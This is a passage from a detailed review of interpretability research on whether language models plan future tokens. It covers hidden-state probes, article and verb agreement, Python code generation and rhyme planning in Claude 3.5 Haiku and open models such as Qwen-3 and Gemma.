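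For response length, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.80 to 0.85 in the chat models and 0.41 to 0.64 in the base models. A correlation of 1 would mean the probe ordered all responses correctly. For the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.82 in the chat models and 0.63 to 0.84 in the base models. The probes also predicted better than chance which of four animals would appear in a story, which of five options the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct.

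To get more data, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off partway, often a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared, and added the hidden states at those points to the ones from the end of the prompt. Part of the measured accuracy may therefore come from text that the model had already written.

How early a final answer becomes readable seems to depend on whether the model can work it out without writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports how well linear probes predict a model's final answer before it starts to reason in text. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1.000 on spotting anachronisms and 0.961 on sports questions, but only 0.778 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved the models' answers most on logical deduction, which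 suggests that the models work out much of the answer to those problems while writing.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

A probe is trained to predict the property of interest, so the probe itself may perform some of the computation that researchers attribute to the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids this problem by compressing hidden states without using any such property.

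An encoder network turns a whole block of hidden states into one vector and replaces it with the nearest of a fixed set of stored vectors. The number of that stored vector is the block's code. A second network must reconstruct the hidden states from the stored vector, so training pushes the code to keep the main differences between blocks. The researchers then count how often each code a for one block occurs together with each code b for another, and calculate the mutual information:

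I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over all pairs of codes

If both codes take two equally likely values and always match, the mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, it is zero.

To test how far ahead a model prepares, the researchers measured the mutual information between the code for the prompt's hidden states, in all layers but the last, and codes for the final-layer states at later positions, which determine the tokens the model writes there. They trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens.

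The pattern was different for path-finding, where the model received a shuffled list of connections and had to write a path of four or six nodes between a fixed start and goal. On the short paths, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. On the long paths, the information stayed comparatively high for all four intermediate nodes. These results would be expected if the model worked back from the goal, but they could also arise because the later nodes are easier to determine from the connections.

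Each graph also had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. On problems the model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prompt's code shared with the correct path that the model did *not* write, relative to the decoy. After next-token training, this ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. After multi-token training, it was 6.3 and 1.8. The prompt contains the connections of all three paths, so their presence there can't explain the difference. The model seems to separate paths that reach the goal from one that doesn't, and to keep some information about an unused correct path. This is one part of search, but it doesn't show that the model compares the two correct paths and chooses between them.

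The method's compression discards information, and the amount that remains depends on the number of codes, so the mutual information values can only be compared within one experiment. The paper doesn't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

### What the text alone predicts

A hidden state is computed from the preceding text, so it can't contain more information about the future than that text does. Decoding can only reveal whether the model has already extracted the information. This is a problem for Dong and colleagues' results, because they didn't compare their probes with a separate predictor trained on the text of the prompt. The probes were far more accurate than the models' own estimates of their response length and choice of animal, but a model can be bad at estimating its own answers even when the prompt makes them easy to predict. For example, "Why are oceans important to the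 global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, and a probe could predict the length just by recognising the type of question.

Dong and colleagues address a related shortcut. If a model must answer yes or no in either French or English, a probe can separate "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no" by detecting only the language, not the answer. They asked models to explain before answering so that the first token would not reveal the answer. This prevents a probe from using the next token to predict the answer, but it could still use the prompt.

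*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states can be used to predict later events in a story. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. A language model then divided each story into about 12 events and labelled every event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. The probes did better than guessing from the labels' overall frequencies for at least four events ahead.

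Jung and colleagues then used a separate model to embed the preceding text, and trained the same kind of probe on those embeddings. The hidden states predicted only the *next* event significantly better than the embeddings did. The models could still represent later events, because the text embeddings may just be very good. But decoding later events from hidden states is not evidence of a plan if someone could predict them about as well from the text alone.

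### Signals that mislead, and signals that go unused

Dong and colleagues found that probes stopped improving with size at 128 hidden units or fewer, which suggests that the information is fairly easy to extract. When they tested the chat models' length probes on prompts from a different dataset, the correlation fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.47–0.64, so some of what the probes had learned was specific to the first dataset.

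A probe can also pick up a signal other than the one the researcher intended. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained the same small decoder on two targets: the model's final answer and the option it was about to mention. They took hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B on reasoning puzzles, just before it first named a wrong option. The decoder identified that option 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, when guessing would give 19%. The low score wasn't simply due to a weak decoder, because it detected artificial final-answer signals that the researchers added to the states.

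They found the opposite with a different model, task and decoder. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about exam questions, the final answer was easier to read from its hidden states than the next option it would mention. We therefore can't assume that answer probes detect only the next few words, but we still need to check whether they do when the hidden states come from shortly before an answer, as some of Dong and colleagues' do.

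Even a probe that reads the right property may find information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal stories, giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Their probe reproduced Dong and colleagues' result on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores (here close to accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among four animals. They then replaced the hidden states at the last prompt token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in under 10% of cases, and in most cases it kept the original animal.

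Hanna and Ameisen also argue that the text before the animal shows no sign of backward planning. For example, one story describes "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

Their intervention is good evidence that the state at the last prompt token usually doesn't decide the animal. It is weaker evidence that the model has no plan anywhere, since later passes can still attend to the original first sentence and any plan stored at its tokens. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that changing a plan spread over several features might require changing all of them. Dong and colleagues report no causal test that would settle the question, and list such tests as future work.

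### What decoding establishes

When a probe beats a strong predictor that reads only the text, this is good evidence that the model has computed something about the future by the probed layer and position, in a form that is easy to read. Jung and colleagues' results for the next event meet this standard. The other studies mostly support the weaker claim that the information is available in the hidden state.

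Dong and colleagues suggest using predicted length to allocate computing power, and a predicted error to trigger a check before the model finishes its answer. Neither use requires the model itself to rely on the hidden-state signal.

Decoding can also help researchers choose where to intervene, but it doesn't show whether the intervention will work. Jung and colleagues steered two of the models they studied along the direction their probe used to predict changes in relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. It had no comparable effect in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probes had predicted events best in that model.

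## Choosing a word to fit a later one: articles, verbs and code

Grammar allows a stricter test of planning than storytelling, because a later word can determine which form of an earlier word is correct. A story can describe many different animals as small and curious, but only a word that starts with a vowel sound can follow "an". The noun in "an accountant" comes just one token after the article, so choosing "an" to suit it is about the easiest backward planning a model could do.

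### From the occupation to the article

The blog post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* identified the last step of this process in GPT-2 Large. Its prompt describes picking a pear from a pear tree and then picking something from an apple tree. The model predicted "an" with 64% probability. When the apple tree was changed to a lemon tree, it predicted "a" instead. Copying the activation of one MLP neuron from the apple run into the lemon run restored half the difference between the two articles' scores. This neuron's output closely matches the vector for "an", so it raises that token's score whenever it is active. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later studied how attention heads in earlier layers activate such neurons in particular contexts.

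Hanna and Ameisen traced the whole path in Qwen-3 14B. Their prompt gives one complete example, about a biologist, and then breaks off after "Someone who handles financial records is". At this last word, the circuit runs as follows:

job description → "accountant" features → say "acc" features → say "an" features → output "an"

All of this happens at one position in one forward pass. The "accountant" features seem to represent accountants in general, not specifically a word the model is about to write. They are part of a plan because the model uses them to choose the article. The circuit also doesn't require the model to store a plan for later, since the next pass could work out "accountant" again from the prompt.

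### Three tasks across model sizes

Hanna and Ameisen tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks in which a planned word determines the form of the word before it.

| Task | Example | Less common form | How often models produce this form when it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is *an* accountant | an | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, over 80% at 14B |
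| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there *is* 1 | is | Just below chance at 4B, always from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es *el* pulpo | la | Rises with size, but never above 60% |

The article task has 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, and "a" is correct for 353 of them. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so the two forms need to be measured separately. The smallest models do always write "a". GPT-2 Large had a similar bias. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

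The small models can work out the later word even when they fail to choose an earlier word that fits it. In the verb task, they gave the right number even after the experimenters had supplied the wrong verb, and when they chose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models can do the arithmetic but not the planning. Timing may be part of the reason. To choose the verb, a model must finish the subtraction early enough in the pass for later layers to use the result, whereas it has another full pass to produce the number.

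The counts of active features fit this explanation. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer "planned word" features active than when they correctly chose "an". The two smallest models had few in either case. Qwen-3 14B had many even when it was wrong, so its remaining errors must have some other cause.

The largest models made a different mistake in the verb task. When the experimenters wrongly supplied "is", Qwen-3 14B and 32B often continued with "1", which agrees with the verb but is the wrong answer to the subtraction.

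In Spanish, the models had few planning features. Those that Hanna and Ameisen found fired on the English word for the planned noun, which has no grammatical gender, and changing them had little effect. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Turning the planned word off and up

To test whether these features affect the article, Hanna and Ameisen selected those that were active at the last word of the prompt and that either raised the planned word's score or fired on that word in many of the texts that activated them most strongly. When the model had chosen the right article, zeroing the features made that article less likely, and when it had chosen the wrong one, multiplying them by five made the right one much more likely, but almost only when the correct article was "an". Amplifying random features did not produce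 this improvement.

The effect is limited to "an" because "a" is the default. Some features signal that an article should come next and raise the scores of both forms, but "a" ends up with the higher score because it is more common. The model needs the "accountant" features to overcome this preference and write "an", whereas it would write "a" before "biologist" even if it had not yet represented the occupation. A correct "an" is therefore fairly good evidence of planning, but a correct "a" is hardly any.

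Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they already have the connection from the noun to the article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough. The mechanism is therefore present in Qwen-3 models below the 14B threshold, the size at which they become reliable at this task.

The verb task showed the same pattern, with effects only when "is" was correct. The comparison is harder to interpret because features for the number 1 were more common than features for larger numbers, and because no model wrongly chose "is" over "are", so there were no such errors to correct.

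Hanna and Ameisen also tried ten Chinese sentences in which a noun determines the measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added the features for another sentence's noun. In the best case, the measure word changed to the new noun's 52% of the time. Ten sentences are too few to estimate how reliable this is, but the result makes it unlikely that the mechanism is limited to English articles.

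### Two simpler explanations

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly. If the vector they add to the residual stream happened to resemble the one for "an", it could lead the model to favor "an" over "a" without an intermediate "say *an*" step.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all other features at their original values, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the planning features then did much less damage, and amplifying them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through later features. They also amplified the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often produced the planned word, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct effect, and it also shows that the features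 make a model set up a noun phrase only when the sentence already calls for an article.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single stored phrase of several tokens. It would then choose "an" as the first step in reciting the phrase, without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence. A model could calculate the 1 and then retrieve the sequence that contains it.

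Better evidence comes from words the model can't have stored. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for a direction in the input token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They trained a linear classifier only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly. After they removed this one direction from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

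They then created 500 artificial tokens whose vectors resembled those of real words, and varied only how far each vector pointed along the vowel direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the artificial token into English, starting from "I saw". As the vector moved towards the vowel end, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models can't have memorised phrases containing tokens that never occurred in training, so they must be applying something like a general rule. However, the artificial word was already in the prompt, so the models could retrieve it instead of generating it.

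For words that weren't in the prompt, Kim and Lee used Wikipedia text and the linear decoder from *Future Lens*. In the best layers, the decoder's top five predictions at the point where the model chooses the article included the word after the article about 90% of the time. They mapped the vowel direction back into the hidden state at this point and changed the state only along that direction. In the best layers, this flipped the article in 84 to 90% of cases.

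These numbers apply only to cases where the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. The effect was strongest in late layers, where the hidden state probably also contains the choice of article, so some of the flips may come from changing that choice directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't identified the circuit, but they show that the link between noun and article is general, which complements Hanna and Ameisen's finding that a specific planned noun affects the article.

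### Steering the answer to a question

In the experiments described so far, the planned word affects the article within the same forward pass. Maar and colleagues tested whether a change at the end of a question can affect an article that the model writes several tokens later. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote 13 questions that suggest each noun. They built steering vectors from these questions in the same way as for rhymes, and added them at a single token near the end of a new question.

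In all 23 models (1 to 32 billion parameters), steering made the target noun more frequent and shifted the article to match. A model steered from "elephant" towards "whale" wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. When a question strongly suggested the original noun, the target noun appeared much less often than in answers to questions that suggested the target. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is usually spread over several positions, so changing one position isn't enough to replace it.

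The paired nouns always differ in article as well as meaning. If a model already represents "an" at the end of the question, the steering vector will also contain this information and could change the article independently of the noun. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information at the end of the question influences both words, but weaker evidence that the noun determines the article.

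The two groups measured different things, which may explain why Maar and colleagues found planning even in 1B models while Hanna and Ameisen put the threshold at 14B. Steering can change how often a model writes "an" even if the model often gets the article wrong without steering. Maar and colleagues also selected easy questions, which at least two of three smaller models had answered correctly.

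They also ran a small experiment on verbs with Gemma3 27B, using questions such as how many keys are left after four of seven are lost. When the right answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. For the keys question, the figures were 93% and 58%. There were only about ten such questions, so this one may account for most of the average effect. When the right answer was 1, steering towards 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a changed plan.

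One check does support planning. Writing "is" into the prompt by hand never led to "1", as it should have if steering had changed only the verb and the model had then picked a number to fit it. The steering vector must therefore contain information about the number itself, at least in the cases where the number changed.

### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and Watts developed a procedure that can look for planning at any distance, without specifying the planned word in advance. They use sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down a layer's output into features instead of predicting that output from the layer's input. A feature counts as a planning feature for a later token if it meets two criteria:

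- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among the tokens whose scores the feature raises most.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and Watts call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but affects it only at the step just before it appears. They use "can't say" if the later token is already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense, and "neither" if the feature encodes no later token.

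These criteria are stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's because, read literally, they exclude "an accountant", which has no token between the article and the noun. But they are also looser, because they don't require the intermediate words to suit the planned one. Suppressing a feature could change the model's whole continuation for some unrelated reason, and the later token would disappear as a result.

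Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B would take about 42 million experiments. Nainani and Watts therefore first select the 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that matter most for the next token, and keep only those that encode a later token. They then suppress groups of about 50 features that encode the same token, and search backwards for the earliest position where suppressing them still removes that token from the output.

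They applied the procedure to 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive on the other 36. They found no rule for which problems fell into which group, and the label could change from one token to the next within a solution.

In one problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It writes `sorted(marks` and then a comma, which leaves room for the argument `key=lambda x: x[1]`. Features for the later "1" are already active before the comma. When Nainani and Watts suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list by the wrong element. The comma is useful only if another argument follows it, so this is a plausible case of backward planning.

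Another of their examples is much less convincing. The model has to compute tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and Watts report that it plans the "2" from as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions begin by asking for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", and a transformer's hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at "find" would be the same if the problem asked for prime numbers, so it can't contain a plan for this formula. The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" instead of "2", and "1" already appears in the prompt, which should have made this a "can't say" case. The procedure may therefore label some features as planning only because suppressing them disrupts the solution.

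Nainani and Watts also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model, which was trained only on next-token prediction. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures were spread at random over the 24 problems, all six would be planning problems about 1% of the time. However, the planning problems may simply be harder.

The base model also showed signs of planning, sometimes towards the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the correct formula. When asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, it prepared to write "max", while the tuned model prepared to sort the digits. Nainani and Watts conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. Hanna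 and Ameisen's results fit this, since the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing "an", though much worse at choosing "is".

Finally, Nainani and Watts gave the tuned Gemma model the opening line from Anthropic's study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line about a starving rabbit. But no group of features met both criteria at any earlier token of the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when features for the rhyming sound and for the compulsion in "had to grab" combined to select the word. Nainani and Watts's working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the rhyme. This negative result comes from a single couplet and one set of features, and Jacopin later redirected rhymes in a model of the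 same size and family by steering transcoder features.

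## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyme comes at the end of a line, so planning one means preparing for a word much further ahead than "accountant" is in "an accountant". A model could instead improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only near the end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had expected the model to improvise. Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, with conflicting results.

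### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the most likely token at each step, and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the computation back from the last word using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

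An important part of the circuit turned out to be at the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second:

The word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for the sounds "eet/it/et", which in turn activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". At the last step, these activate features that promote saying "rabbit", and the model outputs "rabbit".

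Other features in the circuit promote the "ab" sound that both candidates share with "grab".

The candidate features are the most interesting part because neither word is in the prompt. Tracking only the rhyme sound would not require a "rabbit" feature at this point. Having two candidates active at once also resembles the first step of a search, although the experiment does not show Haiku evaluating them and choosing the better one.

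Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the real model. At one token position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature from another poem, and measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention worked only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have removed a plan. But the "green" feature could in principle have acted from any position, so its lack of effect elsewhere is better evidence that the newline has a special role.

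The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the researchers traced the word "like", they found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead, as in Maar and colleagues' example, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" representation therefore affected a word three places before the rhyme, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

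In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was. Neither line rhymes with "light", but in both, the earlier words suit the injected word well.

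Other examples are less impressive. One poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", which looks like an ordinary sentence with the wrong last word. Another injection of "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word. The 70% measures how often the injected word appears at the end of the line, not how often the rest of the line leads up to it. Readers have to judge that from the examples.

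Lindsey and colleagues report finding planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they describe as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of what the model does. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku *can* plan a rhyme, but it gives little idea of how often it does. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, since the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

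### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues developed a simpler test that works on any open model. They used ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and steered the model from one family to another at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each condition they generated 1,000 couplets, 50 from each of 20 test lines.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. The models produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they had produced the correct one without steering, except for two base models that were poor at rhyming anyway. The rest of the second line often changed too. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

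A line can change without preparing for the new rhyme, so Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test. They took the second line of a couplet, deleted its last word and gave the rest to the model without the first line. For example, if the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick", it would now have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". Nothing in this prompt indicates that it comes from a poem or needs a rhyme. If the model still picks an "-ick" word unusually often, the line itself must lead towards that rhyme.

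All 23 models did better than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families came up. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original rhyme. Larger models and instruction-tuned models usually scored higher, but even models with a billion parameters showed the effect. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism".

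The test is well designed because it removes the cue that an improvising model would use. Ordinary lines might still pass without a plan, since a couplet about the evening tends towards words like "night" anyway. This objection is weaker for steered lines, because the first line and its topic stay the same. However, a vector built from "-ight" lines could also encode some of their typical subject matter.

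The bigger limitation is that the test doesn't show when the model began to prepare. A model would pass even if it didn't use the rhyme until two words before the end, then wrote "in the" so that "night" would fit.

Maar and colleagues' study of Gemma2 9B suggests that much of the preparation happens late. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the end of the first line at every token of the second, but they strongly affect the next word only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. When the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run, they recovered 59 to 93% of steering's effect in four couplets. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme information into specific words. Gemma2 9B therefore seems to use the end of the first line throughout the second, without having to select a word before the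 second line starts.

### Qwen-3 looks back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in Qwen-3, but drew a much less favourable conclusion about planning. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the models complete them. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

In one example, Qwen-3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model writes the first half of its line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry then activate and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. They attend to this position because "end of line" features are active there, and they copy its rhyme features into the second line. The rhyme features stay active until the model writes "laid". Qwen-3 represents the rhyme "-ayed"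 in two parts, one for the vowel and one for the final consonant.

Interventions support this account. Amplifying the "near the end" features at the start of the second line made most models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, suppressing either these features or the "end of line" features cut rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The text remained fluent, so the interventions hadn't simply broken the models.

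To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly strong effect given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without steering. In both models, steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme by more than the random variation between samples.

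However, the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line.

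They also had the models finish the steered line without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original line. The figure for the original line was bound to be high because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the original line suits the original rhyme better, which would be a sign of backward planning. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward but shows no strong backward planning in couplets.

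A few circuits in the 14B model were exceptions. They contained a feature for a specific rhyme word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models sometimes adapted the sentence to the word, producing phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more, but even in the 14B model only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context. The model appears to plan two or three words ahead in a small minority of couplets.

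### Moving the rhyme to the newline

Ma and Rui asked where the information that determines the rhyme is stored, and whether it moves. They used activation patching with five pairs of prompts, such as one whose first lines end in "fright" and "fear". When they replaced the state at one position in every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared at these rates:

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the newline |
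|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time shows that in Gemma-3-27B, unlike the other models, control of the rhyme shifts from the last word of the first line to the newline at around layer 30. Patching the newline at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48 to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts and some responded much more than others. A check with steering vectors, which used far more data, gave 85 to 95% at the newline between layers 30 and 40.

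Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline. They ran the original prompt, replacing only the state at the last word, and recorded what five heads wrote at the newline. They then inserted those recorded outputs into a second run with the prompt unmodified, so the new rhyme could reach the output only from the last word through the five heads to the newline. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

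Despite the handoff, Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to the newline. It did equally well when they blocked the last word instead, and failed only when they blocked both. Regeneration scores were highest when both were available. The model apparently has two routes, and patching at a given layer shows which one it normally uses there.

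### Newline experiments in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested Anthropic's newline result on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He gave them three lines of a poem, injected a word feature at the newline and let them write the fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line kept the poem's original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". Over 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder, Jacopin found no reliable shift to the injected rhyme, though a shift close to Haiku's 70% would have been obvious.

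This could be a result of the features Jacopin used. He chose them because they directly raise a word's score, so it isn't surprising that they affect the next token. Haiku's "rabbit" feature may work differently. He therefore also patched the newline's entire state between poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The two newline states did differ, so the newline contains some information about the word before it, but the model uses little or none of it when it rhymes.

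These results agree with Ma and Rui's for the smaller Gemma-3 models. They don't rule out planning, because patching the newline leaves the last word of the third line in place, and the model can still attend to that word directly.

Jacopin's earlier success in redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B shows that steering can force a rhyme at the last moment, but it is not evidence that small models plan rhymes in advance. The prompt ended just before the rhyme word, and steering worked at its final token. Injecting "around" there raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but a feature that raises the score of the next word would do this without any plan. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note to the paper saying that the newline itself had no causal effect in these models. In the later paper, random directions also had their greatest effect at the final token, though that effect was much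 weaker.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies intervened in different ways and had different tests for backward planning.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | How they tested whether the line prepares for the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the newline | Circuit for "like", and examples of altered lines |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average state of a rhyme family, at the last word or newline | Finishing the line without the first line |
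| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | Finishing old and new lines with the first line and steering in place |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Whole hidden state, at the last word or newline | No test |

Maar and colleagues mostly agree with Ma and Rui about the planning site. They also found that most models respond to steering at the last word and not at the newline. They found two exceptions, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, but Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. The claim that only Gemma3 27B has a causal site at the newline is therefore true of the models Ma and Rui studied, but not of open models in general.

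We don't know why these models use the newline. Size alone can't explain it, since Gemma2 9B uses the newline and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma's tokenizer separates a comma from the newline after it, which gives the model a separate token where it could store the rhyme, while Qwen's and Llama's tokenizers combine the two. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way and don't use the newline. Something in how Google trained these two models may be responsible.

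The disagreement over backward planning is more serious, because Maar and colleagues tested Qwen-3 8B and 14B, and so did Hanna and Ameisen. A difference between models therefore can't explain why only one group found that the line leads towards its rhyme. The more likely cause is a difference between their tests.

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme while the model finished the next line. The model therefore had a strong signal about which rhyme to use, and the preceding words may have made little difference. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses a fair number of them, so some features of the original rhyme probably remained active and could have influenced the steered line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the intermediate words were the only source of information about the rhyme. Their test can detect a slight tendency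 for these words to lead to the rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen's would miss.

Both results could be right if the planned rhyme only slightly influences the words leading up to it in Qwen-3's lines. Maar and colleagues have better evidence for some backward planning, because their test isolates the words that such planning would have to affect. But even a weak effect could produce a score above chance, and Hanna and Ameisen's result makes it unlikely that Qwen-3 builds its lines around the rhyme as much as Haiku did with "like a starving rabbit".

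### Changing a plan or changing the cue

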